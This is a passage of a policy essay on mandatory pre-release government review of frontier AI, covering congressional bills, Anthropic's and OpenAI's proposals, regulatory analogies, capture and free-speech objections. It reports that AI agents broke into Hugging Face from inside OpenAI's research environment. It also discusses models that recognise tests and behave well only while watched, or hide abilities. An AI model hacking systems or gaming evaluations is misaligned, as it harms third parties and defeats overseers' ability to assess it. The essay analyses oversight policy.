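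If Bonta wins, a judge could set conditions on OpenAI's internal testing that no official can impose under SB 53. A review before release would not necessarily have prevented the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, had gone through government testing only weeks earlier, but the other had not been released, and the agents attacked from inside OpenAI's research environment. A lawsuit can address that kind of failure, but it is slow. The agents were inside Hugging Face for two and a half days, and California took about four months to file its complaint.

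## Proposals for mandatory review before release

No American law requires developers to have the government examine a frontier model before they release it. Some members of Congress, researchers and developers want such a law. Their proposals are all called mandatory review, but they contain three different rules.

Under a testing requirement, a developer must submit its model for testing but may release it whatever the tests find. A power to block lets officials stop a release if they can show that the model is too dangerous. Under a licensing requirement, the developer cannot release the model until it shows that the model is safe enough.

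Suppose examiners spend a month on a model, find nothing alarming, and can't say whether they missed something, which is a common result in tests of frontier models. If the law only required testing, the developer could release the model. It could also release it if officials had the power to block releases, because they would have no evidence to justify a block. A licensing agency could refuse permission because the developer would have to show that the model was safe. Who has the burden of proof therefore matters a great deal.

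### Bills before Congress

The best-known bill is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and assigns testing to the Energy Department, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories. Developers would have to take part in the testing and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

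The bill only requires developers to have their models tested, so a developer that cooperated fully could release a model that performed terribly. But the bill sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't make clear whether a developer may release a model before they end. If it may not, a slow department could delay a release indefinitely without finding a fault. The bill also creates no appeal process of its own.

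A June 2026 framework, apparently OpenAI's policy paper of that month, would require CAISI to evaluate each frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) pointed out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. A shortage of government staff would therefore let the developer skip the review, whereas under the Senate bill it might delay the developer.

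Other proposals rely more on auditors or lawsuits. According to LawAI, the Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, require transparency and incident reports much like California's, and let CAISI oversee a system of independent private auditors. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, wants CAISI to define the best safety practices for each kind of risk. Liccardo explained in an opinion article that a model that met them would earn its developer protection from state-law liability for that risk. Developers could still choose not to follow the practices, but they would remain open to lawsuits under state law.

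None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. Bills that haven't passed will lapse in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses. The president may be a bigger obstacle than Congress. In September he dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy", according to the Associated Press story *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (ABC News, 2026). *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes a Columbia University professor who expects the administration to veto any regulation. A second professor thinks Republicans have seen the consequences of inaction and may cooperate.

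Mandatory review would also go beyond what most legislators have agreed on so far. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), compares American state bills with foreign rules and finds that they converge on measures such as published safety frameworks and risk assessments.

### Anthropic's three versions

Anthropic has put forward the most detailed company proposals, and they changed considerably between June and November. On 10 June, two days before the Commerce Department's order against the company's models, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that disclosure laws were no longer enough. He wanted rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control,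 and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks in those areas. According to Quartz (2026), fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations.

In October Politico obtained a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the results (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports*, 2026). A federal judge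 rather than an agency would decide whether to halt a model (BagheeraAltered, *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill*, 2026).

The word "imminent" could have made the power nearly useless for biology. If a test showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, an attack might still be a year away, and a judge could reasonably call the danger serious but not imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a proposal from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, and thought it might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic had said the draft represented the policies it had advocated since June, but promised to revise it after the criticism (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

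Amodei published a broader outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, on 30 November. It names five elements of a good law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole field. Government agencies or licensed private organisations would do the testing. They would also attack a company's systems to see whether a thief could get the model weights, according to *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026). The government could block internal training and use as well as releases. Stanton quotes Amodei's condition that such decisions follow a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

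| | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Anthropic, June | Anthropic draft, October | Amodei, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10²⁶ operations | A computing threshold | 10²⁵ operations | Frontier models, no figure |
| Reviewer | Energy Department | Agency or authorised private firms | Evaluators registered with Commerce | Agency or licensed private firms |
| Standard for blocking | None; the developer must take part | Unacceptable risk in four areas | Imminent risk of $1 billion in damage or 50 casualties | Unacceptable risk to the public |
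| Deadline | None for the tests | None given | Evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours | None given |
| Penalty | At least $1 million a day | Tied to worldwide revenue | None reported | None given |
| Appeal or check | None of its own | Safeguards against favouritism | A federal judge decides | An administrative process |
| Internal use | Outside the ban | Not mentioned | Perhaps, since it covers "release or use" | Covered |

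All three Anthropic proposals would create powers to block releases rather than licensing requirements. Anthropic's position on state laws has gone back and forth. In June it wanted them left alone unless Congress passed a law at least as strict, but its October draft would have overridden some of them. In November Amodei wrote that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" (Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). He also disagrees with Liccardo's approach because he thinks complying with a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits (quoted by Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

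### What other companies asked for

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published *People must remain in control of the future* a few hours after Amodei's statement. It proposes limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Deutscher quotes their view that passing each capability threshold "should require demonstrating that sufficient safeguards are in place".

OpenAI's proposed test works like a licence, since the developer has to prove its case first. But a licence needs someone to grant it, and OpenAI's statement is about shared standards. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) describes the aim as an agreement among AI developers. On the published evidence, OpenAI asked for a stricter test than Anthropic did and was less clear about who would enforce it.

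Google DeepMind and Microsoft were vaguer. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep AI under human control. Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman said there was "no path forward without regulation". Neither executive is reported as asking for government review before release, so their statements don't show that all four companies support mandatory review, even though all four spoke in the same week.

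### The academic case for licensing

In May 2023 Altman suggested to a Senate panel led by Blumenthal and Hawley that an agency license the most capable models. The fullest academic argument came two months later in *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), whose many co-authors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The paper gave three reasons why ordinary product rules might fail: dangerous abilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse after release, and models can spread quickly beyond anyone's control. It proposed safety standards, reporting to regulators and some way of enforcing compliance. It discussed licences for releasing frontier models, and possibly for developing them, as one means of enforcement, and warned that large companies might capture the regulator.

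Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, replied the same month in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*. He argued that officials can't know in advance how people will use a general-purpose model, so they should regulate harmful uses. He also argued that licensing would leave the strongest models to a few companies and governments, which he considered a danger in itself. His argument for regulating uses is good when a harmful use is easy to detect and punish, but it doesn't help much with a pathogen, because punishing the person who released it comes too late.

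*An FDA for AI?* (2024), by Daniel Carpenter, a historian of American drug regulation, and Carson Ezell, found several ways in which the approval rules used for medicines fit frontier AI badly. The product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable probabilities on the worst harms, and many companies share responsibility for how a model behaves. Carpenter and Ezell left open the possibility of approval rules later, and thought that better tests and experience with lighter rules could remove some of these difficulties.

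Altman had changed his mind by May 2025, when he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for the American lead. His November 2026 statement is much closer to what he said in 2023.

### What drug and aircraft regulators have

Aircraft regulators have an agreed measure of safety. The FAA expects a manufacturer to show that any failure that would destroy an airliner is "extremely improbable", which its guidance treats as about one failure per billion flight hours. Engineers estimate this from the measured failure rates of parts. They also run physical tests, such as bending a wing under one and a half times the greatest load they expect in service. Drug companies compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who don't, and choose the measure of success before the trial starts.

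Nobody can make a comparable calculation for a frontier model. There is no accepted unit of use, like a flight hour, and no agreed level of risk. The product also keeps changing, since a developer can alter the filters or connect new tools after the test. Unlike bird strikes on an engine, attacks on models are deliberate, and someone writing a jailbreak has probably read about earlier ones.

The best reply is that legislators could require AI testing before anyone has settled how to do it well, as Congress did with drugs. Congress first required companies to show that new drugs were safe in 1938, ten years before the British streptomycin trial that people usually count as the first modern randomised trial. The law asked only for adequate tests by reasonable methods, and the methods improved later, partly because companies now had to convince regulators.

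The same history shows the danger of a deadline that favours release. Under the 1938 law, a company could sell its drug after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. When a company applied to sell thalidomide in 1960, the examiner, Frances Kelsey, kept finding the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days. She was still doing this when doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects. In 1962, Congress changed the law to require FDA approval before a drug could be sold. The June 2026 framework for CAISI would set the same kind of deadline as the 1938 law.

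The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, and two of the planes later crashed, killing 346 people. Anthropic's October draft, which let developers pay their evaluators, would have created a similar conflict of interest.

Approval can also be too slow. In his June essay, Amodei says he wants AI rules modelled on aviation, but he also complains that drugs typically take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. A frontier model would be long obsolete by then.

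### Weak tests and small agencies

Tests can be weak because a model that recognises them could behave well during testing and misbehave afterwards. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of test conversations and real ones. Given one of each, the best model would have picked out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then.

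A model that suspects it is being tested is a bigger problem for tests of behaviour than for tests of skill. It could hide an ability to break into networks, but it can't fake one. Examiners can try to bring out hidden skills by retraining the model on the task, and they can read records of how the company's own staff used it. Both require more access than a developer may want to give voluntarily, which is partly an argument for a legal duty to provide it. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would let officials demand weights and training data.

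Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable with today's science, however good the procedure. This is a reason for officials not to be too confident in a review's result. He still wants the government to be able to block models, because he trusts companies even less to weigh public risks against their own benefits. The AI Futures Project, the research group he writes for, would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, which officials can measure without deciding whether a model is safe.

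Testing capacity is easier to fix than the science of testing. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. If each released six models a year, a plausible but hypothetical number, CAISI would have 30 reviews to do, only slightly more than it has been doing recently. But mandatory reviews would have to be more thorough, and someone would have to defend them in court. The $100 million a year in the Great American AI Act would be at least six times CAISI's current budget. The institute suggests that with so few developers, government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors.

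### Defenders, foreign models and open weights

A review that delays a model's release also delays the work of people who would use it to fix software. This is a strong objection to a rule that treats all access alike. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill applies when a developer gives access to anyone outside its custody, so it would probably have covered Anthropic's release of Mythos Preview to selected defenders. A better law could let vetted defenders start using a model while tests continued, as OpenAI's customers did with GPT-5.6.

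How much a review delay hurts a developer commercially depends on whether its rivals have to wait too. Lotz quotes Amodei calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that waited six weeks while its rivals didn't could lose much of its lead, but a review that applied to all of them would leave their order mostly unchanged.

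Mandatory review is harder to enforce on foreign developers. Congress could bar a Chinese company from selling an unreviewed model in the United States and stop American websites from hosting it, but it could not stop the company from posting the weights on a server in China. Amodei proposes slowing Chinese developers by restricting chips, remote use of data centres and copying of American models. Those measures might preserve the American lead, but they wouldn't make a Chinese model safer. Lifland thinks the lead is far too short for a purely American slowdown to work, and that an agreement with China is probably necessary.

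Mandatory review makes the most sense for American developers that release open-weight models, because even the EU's recall power could do little about copies people have already downloaded. The voluntary June framework reportedly exempts these models.

### Models that never leave the company

A rule about release has no effect on a model that the developer only uses internally. VandeHei and Allen cite a report that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' strongest internal models can no longer be released safely. If the companies agree and withhold those models, examiners might never review them, but staff and automated agents could keep using them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were also working inside OpenAI's research environment.

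Amodei's November outline proposes that a company assess the risks each time it begins training or internally using a new frontier model. The company would then wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment.

Lifland used his group's forecasting model to estimate the effects of these delays. A wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months, and Anthropic's 14 days would postpone it by about two weeks. Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, but he estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. These estimates are very uncertain and depend on the forecast's assumptions, but they suggest that limiting what a company does with its best current model matters more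 than when it starts training the next one.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed instead to regulate the whole company once its spending on AI research was large enough. Officials could then look at internal use and security without deciding when a model that keeps changing counts as a new one. This seems a better fit for internal risks, though a company-wide inspection could miss a dangerous ability in one model, which a review before release is better at finding.

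### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science council, accused Amodei's November plan of regulatory capture, in which companies get rules written or enforced for their own benefit. According to VandeHei and Allen, he called the requirements "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and said they were unworkable for the many small custom models that businesses use.

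The computing threshold is David Sacks's best evidence that the bill would reach beyond Big Tech. Anthropic's October draft set it at 10²⁵ operations, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts today's leading models at around 10²⁷, a hundred times higher. If a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, a training run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $14 million. Many start-ups can afford that, but they may not be able to afford lawyers and evaluators as well.

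Congress could answer much of this objection by raising the threshold or adding a revenue test, as California did. Sacks wrote in October that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. Custom models need a separate rule, because a small firm that adjusts a huge open model might otherwise be held responsible for all the computing used to build it. Guidance from the European Commission avoids this by treating the firm as a new provider only if its changes use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

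A high threshold, however, exempts more of the smaller models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long pointed to the risks of these models, especially ones that people can download and customise. A low threshold covers more of them but burdens more small companies. Sacks and the advocates disagree about which problem is worse, and no threshold will satisfy both.

Some critics outside the administration's camp are also suspicious of Anthropic. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned, and that outside monitors have little effect unless the government can punish a company. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) favours regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it.

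The charge fits the October draft fairly well, because the draft would have covered much smaller developers while making it very hard to block a model from the largest ones. It fits the November outline less well, because the outline would let officials stop Anthropic's own training runs and leave states free to set stricter rules. A company seeking protection from competitors would not need to offer either. Anthropic might still benefit from the law, but that would be a poor reason to reject it if the tests also prevented serious harm.

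### Licensing and free speech

American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, rules that stop people from publishing something before a court has found it unlawful. Opponents can argue that requiring a licence to release a model is a prior restraint on computer code. The main precedent involves Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program in the early 1990s. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence, and in 1995 he sued.

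A federal judge ruled in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech under the First Amendment. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco agreed and held, by two votes to one, that the licensing rules for encryption were unconstitutional. The panel relied on *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 Supreme Court case about film censorship, which requires a licensing system for speech to have a short, definite deadline, prompt review by a court, and limits on officials' discretion. The encryption rules met none of these requirements.

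Bernstein's victory has limited weight as precedent because the full appeals court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government then relaxed its rules in 2000, so the court never issued a final ruling. Another appeals court held that year, in *Junger v. Daley*, that source code is protected speech. But in 2001 a third court, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, let the government restrict code because of what it does when a computer runs it.

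Published model weights are the closest AI equivalent of Bernstein's program, but the comparison is imperfect. The panel stressed that cryptographers read source code to exchange ideas, and it left open whether the same protection applied to code that only machines can read. People learn little by reading billions of weights, but researchers do study and modify them, so a court could still treat publishing them as scientific communication.

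The argument is weaker when a company serves a model over the internet. A law that kept Claude Fable 5 offline until it passed a test would restrict a service, and Anthropic could still publish anything about how the model worked. Opponents would have to argue that the model's answers are speech, or that users have a right to receive them. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech, at an early stage of a case involving the chatbot company Character.AI. Other courts may disagree, especially if officials block a model because of the opinions it expresses rather than its ability to write exploits.

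The constitutional objection is therefore strongest against reviewing open weights, where review before release is also most useful. A duty to be tested would be easier to defend than a licence, particularly if the developer could publish after a short period. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would be safer from constitutional challenge if it set a firm deadline for its tests. Anthropic's October draft, despite its weaknesses, addressed the objection well because a judge would have made the decision.

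Good procedure would be worth having even if courts decided that none of this was speech. After the June shutdown, Rozenshtein argued that Congress must set meaningful standards and a defined process before the federal government switches frontier models on and off.
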